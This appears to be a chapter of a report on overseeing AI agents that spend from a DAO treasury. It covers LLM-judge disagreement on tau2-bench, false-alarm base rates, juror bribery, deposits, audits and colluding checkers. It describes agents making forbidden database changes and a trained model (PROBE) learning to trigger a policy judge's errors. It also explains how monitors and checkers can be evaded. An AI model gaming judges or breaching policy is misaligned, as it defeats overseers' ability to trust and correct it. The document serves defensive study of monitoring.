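The treasury needs judgements about agents that change records under a written policy. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, published in November, compared several ways of making them. Agents based on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini attempted 90 airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench, for a total of 2,160 conversations. Im scored each one in four ways:

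- **Native scoring** compares the final database and the required actions with the benchmark's answer key.
- **A judge** (GPT-4.1 mini) reads the conversation and the tool calls, then passes or fails the agent.
- **A judge with the policy** also receives the policy document.
- **A commit-boundary check** compares two facts: whether the task called for a change to the database, and whether the agent made one. It uses no language model.

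The judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when asked twice, but it agreed with native scoring on only 56.2% of the conversations. Native scoring marked 1,007 conversations as failures, and the judge passed 929 of those. The boundary check agreed with native scoring on 76.1% of conversations and with the judge on 78.2%.

To find out which verdicts were right, Im and a colleague labelled 120 conversations without seeing the scores. In 11 of these, the agent had changed the database when it should have refused. Im also tried stronger judges on this sample and gave them the full conversations. The percentages below are estimates for all 2,160 conversations.

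| Evaluator | Agreed with people on whether the task was done correctly | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct conversations failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60.4% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 61.5% | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 58.0% | 0 | 40 |
| Commit-boundary check | 76.6% | 0 | 2 |
| Native scoring | 81.8% | 0 | 9 |

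Giving the policy to GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest judge, made it catch every forbidden change but also reject most of the correct conversations. A treasury that relied on this judge would accuse many honest operators.

The boundary check scored perfectly on forbidden changes because Im counted only changes that the answer key did not call for, and the check flags every such change by design. It missed 29 of the 53 conversations in which the annotators thought the agent had made the wrong decision about changing data. In 25 of those 29, a change was due and the agent made one, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time. The disputed report purchase is a mistake of this kind. The check would pass it because the DAO needed a report and the agent paid for one.

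No evaluator in the main comparison judged whether the agent had followed the policy more accurately than a rule that always answers "compliant", which would be right in an estimated 68.8% of cases. The two annotators also found this hard, agreeing on 65% of the conversations at first and 74% after narrowing the definition. Both annotators worked at the same company, and all the judges came from one vendor, so other people and models might give different figures.

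Im also tested gates in which a language model reviewed each change before it took effect, and found no significant reduction in forbidden changes. One gate rejected a legitimate request five times because it read only the first 800 characters of each message, and the order status it needed began at character 950. A judge of treasury purchases could make the same mistake if the DAO shortened long logs to save money.

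### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the treasury's agents take 100,000 actions in a year and 100 of them are breaches. Suppose also that a judge catches 90% of the breaches and wrongly flags 5% of the other actions. This hypothetical judge is much better than the guardrail in the Proof-of-Guardrail tests, which caught 54% of unsafe messages.

True alarms: 0.90 × 100 = 90

False alarms: 0.05 × 99,900 = 4,995

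Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms (1.8%) are correct. The judge classifies 95% of all actions correctly, but that figure is misleading because a judge that never flagged anything would classify 99.9% correctly.

At ten minutes per alarm, a person would need almost 850 hours to review the year's alarms. For half of the alarms to be correct, the judge would have to flag only about one in 1,110 innocent actions, instead of one in 20.

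A second judge could help if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. If the DAO acted only when both judges flagged an action, 81 true alarms and about 250 false ones would remain, so nearly a quarter would be correct. Assuming independence is probably too optimistic, because asking Im's judge twice would have added almost nothing, and GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini passed nearly all of the same 11 forbidden changes when given the full conversations.

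In another approach, described in *Think Before You Act* (2026), a model answers a list of questions about each proposed change. The system drops questions that raise alarms too often on past calls, on the grounds that real violations are rare. This removed 17 of 86 questions for the airline, but it could also remove a useful question if the breach that question detects is common.

False alarms do less damage if the judge only selects cases for people to review. Reviewers would find one breach per 57 flagged actions, compared with one per thousand actions chosen at random. The DAO should still review a random sample of unflagged actions, because otherwise it would never learn about the ten breaches the judge missed.

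### Measuring something else

The DAO could use a measure that a program can calculate as a proxy for favouritism, such as the share of an agent's spending that goes to connected firms. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom warned that people rewarded only for the measurable part of a job shift their effort away from the rest. For example, if the treasury accepts any price up to 10% above the median offer, an agent that wanted to help its operator could collect several expensive offers to raise the median, or the operator's firm could meet the price limit by delivering a worse report.

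AgentCity has a measure of this type, which limits how concentrated its task assignments are. Ruan and Zhang calculate that, with at least 15 producers, none can receive more than about 63% of the tasks. In the treasury, a similar limit could penalise a firm that was simply the best supplier. It would also miss an operator who owned five small firms, unless somebody had linked the firms.

A model can learn to exploit a judge's errors. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to pose as a customer and provoke a flight-booking agent into breaking its policies. For four of the 20 policies, a language model helped judge whether a breach had occurred. Two people who checked 208 of these cases almost always agreed with each other, but the judge agreed with them in only 39.6%. For a rule that required confirmation before any change, every reported breach they checked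 was wrong. During one version of the training, the number of breaches the judge reported under that rule rose from 133 to 302, and a simple programmed check confirmed none of them. The small model had learned to trigger the judge's errors. An operator could use much the same method to find the opposite kind of error, purchases that a judge wrongly approves.

The trained testers were still useful. When Mishra and colleagues rescored the results without the judge, the best testers had exposed breaches of 11 of the 20 policies, while a fixed script had exposed a breach of only one. A DAO could use such testers to look for unforeseen cases before it admits an agent.

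### Comparing many purchases

The DAO could also test an agent for bias by comparing its purchases with other agents' choices. Suppose that when a particular firm competes for an order, other operators' agents choose it 25% of the time. Its owner's agent chooses it in 70 of 200 comparable purchases, or 35%. An unbiased agent would be expected to choose it about 50 times, with a standard deviation of

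√(200 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 6.1

An unbiased agent would choose the firm 70 or more times in only about one in a thousand such samples. Seven out of 20 purchases is also 35%, but an unbiased agent would choose the firm at least that often about 21% of the time. The test therefore needs a long record, and the operator's firm may have collected a lot of money before the record is long enough.

The comparison also has to be fair. The operator's agent might mostly buy the kind of report that firm specialises in. If the other operators belong to a ring that favours the same firm, their 25% is too high. AgentCity instead compares an agent with its own past behaviour and freezes its work if it deviates too far. That might catch an operator who swaps the model, but an agent that was biased from the start would look normal.

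### Leaving less to judge

Removing opportunities for favouritism is often easier than detecting favouritism. The DAO could hide the sellers' names from the agent until it has chosen an offer, although a distinctive writing style might still reveal which offer came from the operator's firm. The DAO could also provide the list of offers itself, so that no operator controls which offers its agent sees.

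Cao's comparison of the two τ²-bench policies partly supports this idea. The retail policy had two gaps, but neither affected any task because the tools refused further changes once an agent had modified an order. The airline tools had fewer such checks. The retail policy is also simpler, so Cao cannot tell how much of the difference came from the tools.

Refusals need not stop agents from finishing their work. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that, among runs with at least one refusal, agents completed the task in 52 of 68 airline runs and 108 of 131 retail runs. For the treasury, the natural restriction is to block purchases from connected firms until a person approves them.

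AgentCity sorts the checking of finished work into three tiers. The treasury examples here are invented:

| Tier | Used for | Treasury example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare hashes | Outputs that should always be identical | A supplier's weekly total |
| 2. Repeat the work and look for a consensus | High-value tasks | Several agents rank the offers for an expensive report |
| 3. Refer to people | Contested outputs | A rival complains that the agent favoured its operator's firm |

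Most of the treasury's work could stay in the first tier, which costs almost nothing. Having other agents repeat a purchase decision is useful against a biased operator if those agents belong to different operators and receive the full list of offers. But if they all use the same model, they may agree because they share the same bias.

Clause D would mostly end up in the third tier, but only after someone contested a purchase. Since a losing supplier may not know enough to complain, the DAO should also refer a random sample of purchases to people.

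## Disputes, audits and penalties

Suppose the supplier that offered the 7,000-token report finds out who owns the winning firm and suspects a breach of clause D. Turning that suspicion into a penalty might work like this:

1. **Claim.** The supplier names the payment and the clause, and locks up a bond of 1,000 tokens, which it loses if the accusation fails.
2. **Evidence.** The operator has a week to hand over the log entries for the purchase, including the rejected offers.
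3. **Challenge period.** The operator can contest the claim. If it doesn't, the claim stands.
4. **Vote.** Jurors read the evidence and decide.
5. **Appeal.** The loser can pay for a larger jury.
6. **Penalty.** A smart contract takes some or all of the operator's deposit, which the operator locked up before its agent got access to the treasury. This is called slashing.

The bond discourages frivolous accusations but can also discourage honest ones. A supplier with a 60% chance of winning will lose its 1,000-token bond 40% of the time, so complaining is worthwhile only if a successful claim pays more than about 667 tokens. Part of the operator's penalty could fund that reward.

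### Kleros and UMA

Kleros is a blockchain-based court. People who want to be jurors lock up its token, PNK, in a subcourt for a particular subject. *An Efficient and Decentralized Blockchain-based Commercial Alternative (Full Version)* (2022) describes how a marketplace would use it. The buyer or seller who complains pays the jurors' fee into a smart contract. Kleros then draws jurors at random, and they receive the subcourt's instructions on how to assess the evidence. Jurors submit hidden votes and pay a penalty if they don't reveal them later.

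In Kleros, a person's chance of being selected as a juror is proportional to the number of tokens they lock up, according to *Accord* (2026), which proposes a similar court for the Solana blockchain. The option with the most votes wins. Each appeal doubles the jury and adds one juror, so a jury of three grows to 7, 15, 31 and then 63.

UMA is an oracle that accepts a proposed answer unless someone disputes it during a challenge period. Anyone proposing an answer posts a bond. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) gives the challenge period as two hours to two days. If someone disputes the answer, holders of UMA's token vote within 48 to 96 hours, and those who vote incorrectly lose some of their tokens.

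UMA's largest test is Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, reconstructed its history from blockchain records and counted 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposed answers, or about 1%. A first dispute can reset the question for a new answer, while a later one can lead to a vote. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) found disputes in less than 1% of the markets UMA had settled.

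This makes UMA cheap to run, because very few questions need a vote. The low rate is weak evidence of accuracy, however, since a wrong answer that nobody checks leaves the same record as a correct one. Polymarket's bettors have a reason to check because they have money at stake on each answer, but a supplier that never learns why it lost a sale has no such reason.

### Why jurors vote with the majority

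*Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors* (2022) points out that if every juror received a flat fee, anonymous jurors with no interest in the outcome could vote at random and still collect it. Kleros therefore pays only the jurors who vote with the winning side. They share the fees and the deposits that the other jurors lose.

Take a jury of three with a total fee of 90 tokens, where each juror risks 100. If they all agree, each earns 30. If they split two to one, the minority juror loses 100 and the others each gain 45 + 50 = 95. Now suppose a juror thinks that each of her colleagues will vote "breach" with probability *q*, independently of the other. Her expected gain from voting "breach" instead of "compliant" is

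130*q*² − 130(1 − *q*)² = 130(2*q* − 1)

She should vote "breach" whenever *q* is above one half. Her own opinion of the evidence matters only because it helps her predict what her colleagues will think.

The designers expect jurors to coordinate on the truth, because it is the most obvious answer for people who cannot communicate. Economists call such an answer a focal point or Schelling point. In 2020, *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* noted that nobody had measured Kleros's error rate, so the idea that its focal point was the truth remained a conjecture.

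The conjecture is plausible when the evidence is clear, such as when a supplier never delivered a report. It is less plausible when the proof of favouritism is on page 40 of a log. A juror who has read that far may expect the other jurors to have stopped at page five, and the payment rule then rewards her for voting as if she had stopped there too.

Appeals to a larger jury can correct mistakes, but they can also entrench them if each juror is more likely to be wrong than right. If each juror independently reaches the right verdict 70% of the time, a jury of three deciding by majority is right 78% of the time, and a jury of 63 is almost always right. But if a misleading document reduces each juror's accuracy to 40%, a jury of three is right 35% of the time and a jury of 63 only about 5%.

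Paying jurors who vote with the majority also makes an unusually cheap bribe possible, which Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, described in 2015. An operator promises 131 tokens to any juror who votes "compliant" and ends up in the minority. In the example above, a juror whose colleagues both vote "breach" would receive 31 tokens for voting "compliant" and 30 for voting "breach". If her colleagues split, she earns 95 either way. If both vote "compliant", she earns 30 for voting "compliant" and loses 100 for voting "breach". Voting "compliant" is therefore never worse for her. If all three jurors vote "compliant", nobody is in the minority and the operator pays nothing.

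A briber has to make more promises when appeal juries are larger. As a last defence, Kleros lets users fork the court, abandoning a captured version and continuing with another.

A court could also stop punishing judges who end up in the minority. *Towards a Privacy-Preserving Dispute Resolution Protocol on Ethereum* (2023) argues that a judge on the losing side has not necessarily been careless or dishonest. In its design, judges propose resolutions without locking up a deposit, users vote on the proposals, and the judge whose proposal wins receives the fee. Non-transferable tokens record how well each judge's proposals did. With no deposit to lose, judges need not fear dissenting, but they can still gain by guessing what will be popular.

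### The mineral deal vote of March 2025

UMA lets all its token holders vote on a dispute, rather than a randomly drawn jury, and weights each vote by the number of tokens held. In March 2025, its voters had to settle a Polymarket question, on which about $7 million had been traded, about whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with Donald Trump before April. They chose "Yes", although the two governments had not signed a deal.

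Critics argue that one holder had too much power. *Accord* states that a single participant with about 25% of UMA's voting power changed the outcome. A 2025 survey of decentralised prediction markets, also titled *SoK*, reports that five wallets controlled 45.6% of the votes and 13 controlled more than 65%, which is enough to pass a result. It adds that voters may be afraid to vote for the correct answer once a large holder has visibly backed a wrong one.

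Polymarket agreed that the result contradicted its own clarification of the question but refused refunds, saying the market had not failed. If the threshold was 65%, other voters must have supplied at least 40 percentage points. They may have feared the large holder or read the question the same way, and the voting shares don't show which.

A larger dispute a few months later was over the meaning of "suit". *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) describes a market with over $200 million in trading on whether President Zelenskyy would wear a suit before July. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, and UMA's voters decided on "No". Traders complained of centralised control and subjective interpretation, while UMA's co-founder Hart Lambur rejected claims of manipulation. Jurors would have the same difficulty interpreting "favour"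 in clause D.

Jurors cannot return a correct verdict if the permitted answers don't include it. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) cites a market on the 2024 World Blitz chess championship. Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi were both declared winners, but the system could record only one. The treasury's jurors should therefore be able to answer "not enough evidence" as well as "breach" and "compliant".

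Language models might make such votes cheaper. Wen and colleagues asked five models to settle 259 disputed Polymarket questions, and the best agreed with UMA's result in 89.6% of cases. They told the models to use only information from before each decision, but a model might have learned the result in training. The test also measures only agreement with UMA's voters, who may be wrong. When the models predicted from a question's wording whether anyone would dispute it, the best was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The DAO therefore probably can't predict disputes by rereading the treasury rule.

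### AgentCity's panel and the cost of bribing it

AgentCity gives the final say to a panel of people who can freeze or unfreeze agents, order penalties and amend the constitution. Ruan and Zhang set a minimum of five members and recommend seven. Members may not rule on cases that involve their own agents, and removing a member requires a two-thirds majority.

Each member locks up a deposit. Ruan and Zhang argue that a briber must compensate two-thirds of the *q* members for losing theirs, so the bribe must cost at least

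⌈2*q*/3⌉ × deposit

The brackets mean rounding up. If a job is worth $100,000 and each of seven members deposits a seventh of that, $14,286, then bribing five of them costs $71,429. Ruan and Zhang conclude that bribery would be irrational unless the briber stood to gain more than about 70% of the job's value.

This is a derivation, and nobody has observed such a panel resisting a bribe. Several of its assumptions look weak:

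- **Five members may be more than a briber needs.** One rule prevents a member from being the sole approver of more than two similar decisions in a row, so a single member can apparently approve some decisions alone. Bribing that member would have to cover only one deposit, $14,286.
- **A bribed member may never lose the deposit.** If members expect a 10% chance of losing it, $1,429 each would cover the risk, or $7,143 for five. Once five members have taken bribes, the other two cannot reach the five votes needed to punish them.
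- **One deposit may protect several jobs.** If the same panel oversees ten jobs of $100,000 at once, $71,429 might buy influence over $1 million.

Ruan and Zhang recognise that a bribed majority could protect itself, so they add an automatic watchdog. It flags a member who approves more than 95% of cases or more than 20 in a row. Two alerts about the same member freeze the system, and every unflagged member must agree to lift the freeze. Bribed members could avoid being flagged by rejecting a harmless request now and then. Honest members could be flagged by accident. If 95% of requests deserve approval, there is a 34% chance that 21 consecutive requests all deserve it.

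In the prototype, each member's deposit is worth about $12.50, so by the same formula bribing five of them would cost $62.50. Ruan and Zhang describe the prototype amounts as illustrations and leave testing the larger ones for later work.

### How large the deposit must be

An operator's deposit should make a breach unprofitable on average. Suppose a breach gains *G*, the DAO detects it with probability *p*, and the operator keeps the gain but loses a deposit *D* if caught. The expected profit is *G* − *pD*, which is negative only if

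*D* > *G*/*p*

If an operator can gain 5,000 tokens by steering purchases to its own firm and the DAO would notice 10% of the time, the deposit must exceed 50,000 tokens. The answer changes with the circumstances:

| Circumstances | Deposit must exceed |
|---|---|
| The operator keeps the gain and loses the whole deposit if caught | 50,000 |
| The DAO also recovers the gain if it detects the breach | 45,000 |
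| The penalty is only a third of the deposit | 150,000 |
| Half of the discoveries come after the operator has withdrawn the deposit | 100,000 |
| The operator commits one breach a week and the DAO audits after 13 weeks | About 87,000 |

In the last case, the operator has gained 65,000 tokens by the time of the audit. If the audit has a 10% chance of detecting each breach, it will detect at least one 75% of the time, so the penalty must be about 87,000 tokens (65,000/0.75) for the expected loss to equal the gain. The DAO should therefore hold deposits after an agent's last payment for at least as long as suppliers have to complain.

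Ruan and Zhang use the same condition, with an assumed detection rate of 80.5% and a penalty of a third of the deposit. Under these assumptions, deterring a breach worth $100,000 requires a deposit of $376,259. They acknowledge that the prototype's smallest deposit would deter only breaches worth less than about ten cents, and that the larger deposits could exclude all but wealthy operators. Locking up 50,000 tokens for a year costs an operator 5,000 tokens if it could have earned 10% elsewhere.

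Wrongful penalties make participation even more expensive. If the DAO wrongly penalises honest purchases with probability *f*, a breach raises the risk of a penalty only from *f* to *p*, so the deposit must exceed *G*/(*p* − *f*). With *f* at 0.1%, this is 50,505 tokens, hardly more than before. But an honest operator that makes 1,000 purchases a year would lose, on average, one deposit a year, so few would join. Appeals and smaller penalties for first offences would reduce these losses, although smaller penalties also deter less.

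Banning dishonest operators can supplement the deposit. If an operator expects to earn 30,000 tokens in future profit from the treasury, a ban would cost it as much as losing 30,000 tokens of deposit, so a deposit of just over 20,000 would be enough. But if the operator can return under a new identity for 1,000 tokens, the ban costs it only 1,000 and the deposit must rise to about 49,000.

Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick found in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) that when people can easily change names, a community has to distrust every newcomer somewhat, including the honest ones. The treasury could limit new agents to 500 tokens per payment and raise the limit as they build a record. AgentCity instead charges a registration deposit of a tenth of the job's value. It returns the deposit when an agent leaves with no unfinished work, so the operator would lose none of it if a breach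 were discovered later.

### How many payments to audit

Random audits find breaches that nobody complains about. The formula for checking random parts of a model's run applies here too. If 1% of actions are breaches and the samples are independent, the chance that *n* samples include at least one breach is 1 − 0.99^*n*. This reaches 95% when *n* is log 0.05 / log 0.99 = 298.1, so the DAO needs 299 samples, which would take about 50 hours to check at ten minutes each. If 0.1% of actions are breaches, the DAO needs 2,995 samples and about 500 hours.

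These numbers hold only if the auditor recognises every breach in her sample. If she recognises only 60%, the rate she can detect falls from 1% to 0.6%, and she needs 498 samples. She might recognise fewer than 60% of the breaches of clause D.

An audit sample large enough to reveal breaches may still do little to deter them. Suppose the treasury makes 100,000 payments a year and 1,000 are breaches. Auditing 299 payments will almost certainly uncover at least one breach, but each breach has only a 0.3% chance of being in the sample. For this audit alone to deter an operator who could gain 5,000 tokens from a single breach, the operator's deposit would have to be about 1.7 million tokens.

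Simple random sampling is even less suitable for rare, large breaches. Suppose 1,000 of the payments are for 9,000 tokens and the other 99,000 are for 50. A random sample of 299 would contain about three large payments. If the auditor instead made each payment's chance of being sampled proportional to its amount, each 9,000-token payment would have an 18% chance of being chosen, compared with 0.1% for each 50-token payment. Checking all 1,000 large payments would cover about 65% of the money.

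Operators would split large purchases to avoid checks, so the auditor should select purchases by the total paid to each supplier as well as by individual amount. She should also check every purchase from a connected firm and a small random sample of everything else. Nobody should know which payments she will check until the agents have made them.

### Validators who do not check

Validators may have no financial reason to carry out audits when breaches are rare. Suppose a validator spends two tokens' worth of effort checking each payment and earns 2,000 tokens for finding a breach. Checking is profitable if more than one payment in a thousand is a breach. If breaches are rarer, the validator saves money by approving every payment without checking it, and operators may notice that this is happening.

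This is the verifier's dilemma, a term from *Demystifying Incentives in the Consensus Computer* (Luu, Teutsch and colleagues, 2015). With the treasury's numbers, the two sides are balanced when operators breach the rule in 0.1% of payments and validators check 10% of all payments. Operators with a 50,000-token deposit then gain nothing from a 5,000-token breach, and validators just cover their costs. Larger rewards reduce breaches but cannot eliminate them, because validators would have no reason to check if there were none to find.

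One remedy would be for the DAO to secretly include fake violations among the payments under review and penalise validators who approve them. If 1% of cases are fake, a penalty above 200 tokens makes the expected loss from skipping a check greater than the two tokens saved. TrueBit, a 2017 design for outsourcing computation from a blockchain, relied on deliberate errors of this kind. The fakes have to look genuine, which is easy for a payment of 12,000 tokens but difficult for a subtle case of favouritism.

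Hidden votes are meant to prevent copying, which has happened on Bittensor, a running blockchain network in which validators score the work of AI services. Bittensor limits scores that lack the support of validators holding a majority of the deposits, and it pays validators more when their scores are close to the consensus. Because the scores were public, a validator could copy other validators' scores and get paid without testing anything. Bittensor's developers added a delay during which new scores stay encrypted.

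The delay leaves copiers with only old scores, so it works best when service quality changes quickly. If the rankings barely change, last week's scores are nearly as good as today's. Hidden votes would help even less in the treasury, because most payments comply with the rule and a lazy validator can write "compliant" every time without seeing anyone else's answer. Planted breaches would catch that validator, so the DAO should use them alongside hidden votes.

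Collusion is harder to prevent. Ruan and Zhang consider three checkers who vote on a piece of work, with two approvals enough to accept it. Each honest checker has a 50% chance of noticing a subtle manipulation. They calculate a detection rate of 87.5% with no colluders, 75% with one and zero with two. Averaging over the likely number of colluders gives a detection rate of 80.5%, which they use to calculate their deposit of $376,259.

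That average seems too high. It counts the manipulation as detected if one honest checker notices it, although the other two could still approve the work. If rejection takes two objections, the detection rate falls to 50% with no colluders and 25% with one. The average then falls to about 41%, and the deposit rises to about $738,000. Ruan and Zhang also assume that checkers make independent mistakes. They calculate that perfectly correlated mistakes would reduce the average to 48% and raise the deposit to $631,145. Mistakes could be correlated in this way if all the checkers used the same model.

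Ruan and Zhang also assume that a deposit worth about $2.50 reduces the proportion of agents willing to collude from 90% to 12%, but they give no data on how agents or operators respond to deposits. A single operator with many Sybil identities could control much more than 12% of the pool. If it controlled 30%, it would fill at least two of three randomly drawn places 22% of the time.

With seven checkers rather than three, an operator needs four places for a majority instead of two, but the checking costs 2.33 times as much. The DAO should also draw checkers who use different models and work for different operators. It could let a colluder who reports the others keep its deposit and collect a share of theirs, so that each colluder risks being reported by the rest.

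### Faults that no program can establish

A smart contract can take a deposit automatically when the evidence is mathematical. Ethereum, for example, slashes validators who sign two conflicting statements about the same block, because anyone can verify the two signatures. The treasury contract could do the same if an operator signed two different versions of its log or failed to publish a Merkle root by the deadline.

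Favouritism leaves no proof of that kind. Eigen Labs calls a fault *intersubjective* if informed observers would broadly agree that it happened but no program can prove it. A blatant breach of clause D might qualify. Even fair-minded jurors might disagree about subtler cases, such as a small preference between two good reports.

Ruan and Zhang estimate that human reviewers would detect 70% to 90% of outputs with the right format but the wrong meaning, whereas comparing hashes would detect almost none. For agents that waste computing resources, their estimate for reviewers is 20% to 40%. They present no measurements to support these ranges. They also point out that no deposit is large enough to deter a breach if the chance of detection is zero.

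If a vote can confiscate an operator's deposit, the operator has to trust the voters as well as the code. AgentCity splits each confiscated deposit equally between the treasury and an insurance pool for agents harmed by others' breaches. If the treasury DAO split deposits this way and let its members judge the cases, they would profit from every guilty verdict. Paying the confiscated money to the harmed supplier, or destroying it, would remove most of that incentive.

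Penalties under clause D should also reflect how certain the jurors are. The DAO could reasonably require two-thirds of the jury to agree before any deposit is lost, limit the loss for a first offence, and hold the money until the appeal period ends. If a smaller majority finds a breach, the DAO could leave the deposit alone but still protect its members by requiring human approval for that agent's future purchases.

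Clarifications can make it unclear which version of a rule the jury should apply. Nechepurenko found 1,549 clarifications by market creators on Polymarket. Most arrived after the system had asked UMA for an answer but before anyone had proposed one. The wording of a bet could therefore change after people had bought it. The DAO can publish clarifications of clause D, but they should apply only to later purchases.

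### Suspending an agent in an emergency

A jury that takes a week to rule is too slow to stop an agent that is already emptying the treasury, so somebody must be able to halt the agent before the hearing.

AgentCity automatically freezes an agent's task if the output differs too much from the agent's past work, or if the agent uses more than 40 tools or sends too many messages. Three freezes in 20 minutes stop the whole job. Ruan and Zhang expect about 2.3% of normal outputs to trigger the first test, assuming the differences follow a bell curve, which they have not yet checked. At that rate, an agent that completed 100 tasks a day would have about two of them frozen by mistake.

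An attacker could also feed an agent strange inputs to provoke three freezes and stop a competitor's job. To make this harder, Ruan and Zhang allow agents with good reputations up to six freezes before the job stops. They also double the 20-minute counting period after each emergency stop. The longer period seems to help the attacker, because it gives more time to accumulate the required freezes.

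People can exercise judgement, but they need enough power to act quickly. On Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, nine members of a twelve-person council can make emergency changes without waiting for a vote. In May 2025, attackers stole about $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. Sui's validators refused to process transactions from the attackers' accounts, which froze about $160 million, and later voted to recover the money. The freeze saved users from large losses, but it also showed that the validators could block any account if enough of them agreed.

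AgentCity goes further and lets one senior panel member act alone when too few others are available. The system marks such actions and requires an audit afterwards. A bribed senior member could do serious damage before that audit, especially by unfreezing a dishonest agent.

The treasury can reduce this risk by making it easier to stop payments than to release them. For example, any two of seven key holders could suspend an agent for 72 hours, but extending the suspension or ending it early would take five. The key holders should not be able to move funds or change the rule. A suspension should withdraw the agent's permission in the treasury contract, because a dishonest operator could disable a stop command on its own server.

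Two malicious key holders could still suspend a rival's agent every few days, so each holder should have a limited number of suspensions before the members vote on whether to renew that power. Suppliers and contributors also need to be paid during a suspension. The DAO could let a second operator's agent pay approved invoices, with a smaller cap on each payment.

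## Comparison with compliance monitoring in finance, auditing and AI regulation

Finance has long had similar problems. Stockbrokers let customers' programs trade through their accounts, banks move money for people whose purposes they don't know, and auditors give an opinion on a year's transactions after testing a fraction of them. Many of their methods have a counterpart in the treasury. But finance also relies on named companies, private records and courts, which a decentralised network may not have.

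### Limits on automated trading

In the United States, Rule 15c3-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires brokers that give customers access to a stock exchange to reject any order that would take a customer over a preset credit or capital limit (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). They must also reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate another order. The checks apply to single orders and to totals, so they correspond roughly to clauses A and B.

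The broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control", review them at least once a year and have its chief executive certify them annually. It can let a customer that is also a registered broker run some of the legal checks, but it must apply the financial limits itself. It stays responsible even for the checks it delegates.

The EU's equivalent is RTS 6, a set of technical standards from the European Commission (2016). It follows a trading program from approval to yearly review:

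1. **Before use.** A designated person authorises the program, and the firm sets limits on the price, value and number of its orders.
2. **At each order.** Software blocks orders outside the limits. If a strategy repeats itself too many times, the system switches off until a designated employee turns it back on.
3. **During trading.** Staff watch for disorderly trading, with alerts within five seconds of an event. The firm must be able to cancel all its open orders at once.
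4. **Afterwards.** Another system searches for market manipulation, and the firm compares its own logs with those of the exchange and its other partners.
5. **Every year.** The firm validates the whole arrangement, and reviews whether its surveillance produces too many false alerts or misses too much.

Comparing logs in this way also exposes missing entries, because an outsider holds a second record of every order. The blockchain provides a second record of the treasury's payments, but the offers have no second record unless suppliers keep one.

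A dozen operators paying from one treasury are much like customers who trade through one broker. RTS 6 requires every customer's order to pass through the broker's own controls, separately from any the customer runs, and only the broker may change the limits. By the same reasoning, the treasury contract should enforce the caps even if every operator's guardrail already does.

More recent guidance from ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, covers programs that divide a large order into small ones. In its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), ESMA expects firms to apply the limit to the original order as well as the small ones, and to keep a running total in case a faulty program keeps sending small orders.

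Clause A also lets agents split a large payment. If the members want to prevent this, the contract could require each payment order to carry the hash of its invoice and apply the limit to the total for that invoice. A supplier could still issue three invoices, and then somebody would have to decide whether they were for one purchase.

ESMA also separates hard blocks, which traders cannot override, from soft blocks, which warn them at a lower threshold. The treasury might likewise block payments above 10,000 tokens and require a person to confirm those between 8,000 and 10,000.

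Such controls still fail after many years of regulation. FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations* describes a firm that had set one volume limit too high to be effective. Until July 2025, the firm also had no adequate system for reviewing how its traders overrode soft blocks. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles With Nasdaq Over Coding Error That Crashed a Stock* describes a broker whose software was supposed to pause any order larger than 40% of a stock's average daily volume. A coding error let a large mistaken order through, and the stock's price briefly crashed. Nasdaq found that the broker's controls had been inadequate for more than two years.

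A smart contract would prevent casual overrides, but it would not correct a limit that was too high, and a coding error in it could be harder to fix.

### Money-laundering alerts

Banks look for suspicious payments and report them, because they cannot block every odd one. According to Swift, which runs the main international payment messaging network, most banks use software that compares transactions with known patterns of illicit behaviour. Some also look for changes in a customer's usual behaviour. Employees review the resulting alerts, turn some into cases and decide which cases to report to the authorities.

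Very few alerts lead to a report. Napier AI, which sells monitoring software, cites a large community bank described in a 2020 report by the US Government Accountability Office. In 2018 the bank reviewed about 7,000 alerts, opened 60 investigations and filed nine suspicious activity reports, or about one report for every 780 alerts.

Larger banks seem to do better. Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, an industry survey, counted about 16 million alerts and over 640,000 reports in 2017, a rate of 4%. According to the law firm Sidley (2020), the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, FinCEN, used the same institute's estimate that 42% of cases lead to a report. If both figures describe the same banks, they imply about 1.5 million cases, so staff dismissed roughly nine alerts in ten without opening a case. The hypothetical judge of clause D, with under 2% of its alarms correct,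 would be roughly comparable to bank monitoring.

All these rates measure how often employees agreed with the software. Nobody finds out whether most of the dismissed alerts involved innocent activity, and a report records only a suspicion. The number of launderers who never trigger an alert is also unknown.

The reports have some value to investigators. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Bank Secrecy Act filings used in most IRS-CI financial crime investigations* (2026), nearly 80% of the US tax agency's criminal investigations last year had a main subject associated with a suspicious activity report. That figure doesn't measure what share of reports were useful. GAO found that law enforcement agencies had reviewed at least 60% of all such reports by December 2019. The Dutch banking association (NVB) argues in *AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring* that machine learning can reduce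 false alerts and detect behaviour that fixed rules miss, although the benefit will vary between banks.

American banks must also report cash transactions above $10,000, and these rules address a problem that clause B leaves open. GAO explains that a bank must add up a day's cash transactions if it knows they were made by or on behalf of the same person. The bank can do this because it has checked its customers' identities, whereas the treasury contract has only addresses. Some payroll customers are exempt, subject to a yearly review. The treasury could similarly exempt a payroll company that would otherwise make ten contributors share one allowance.
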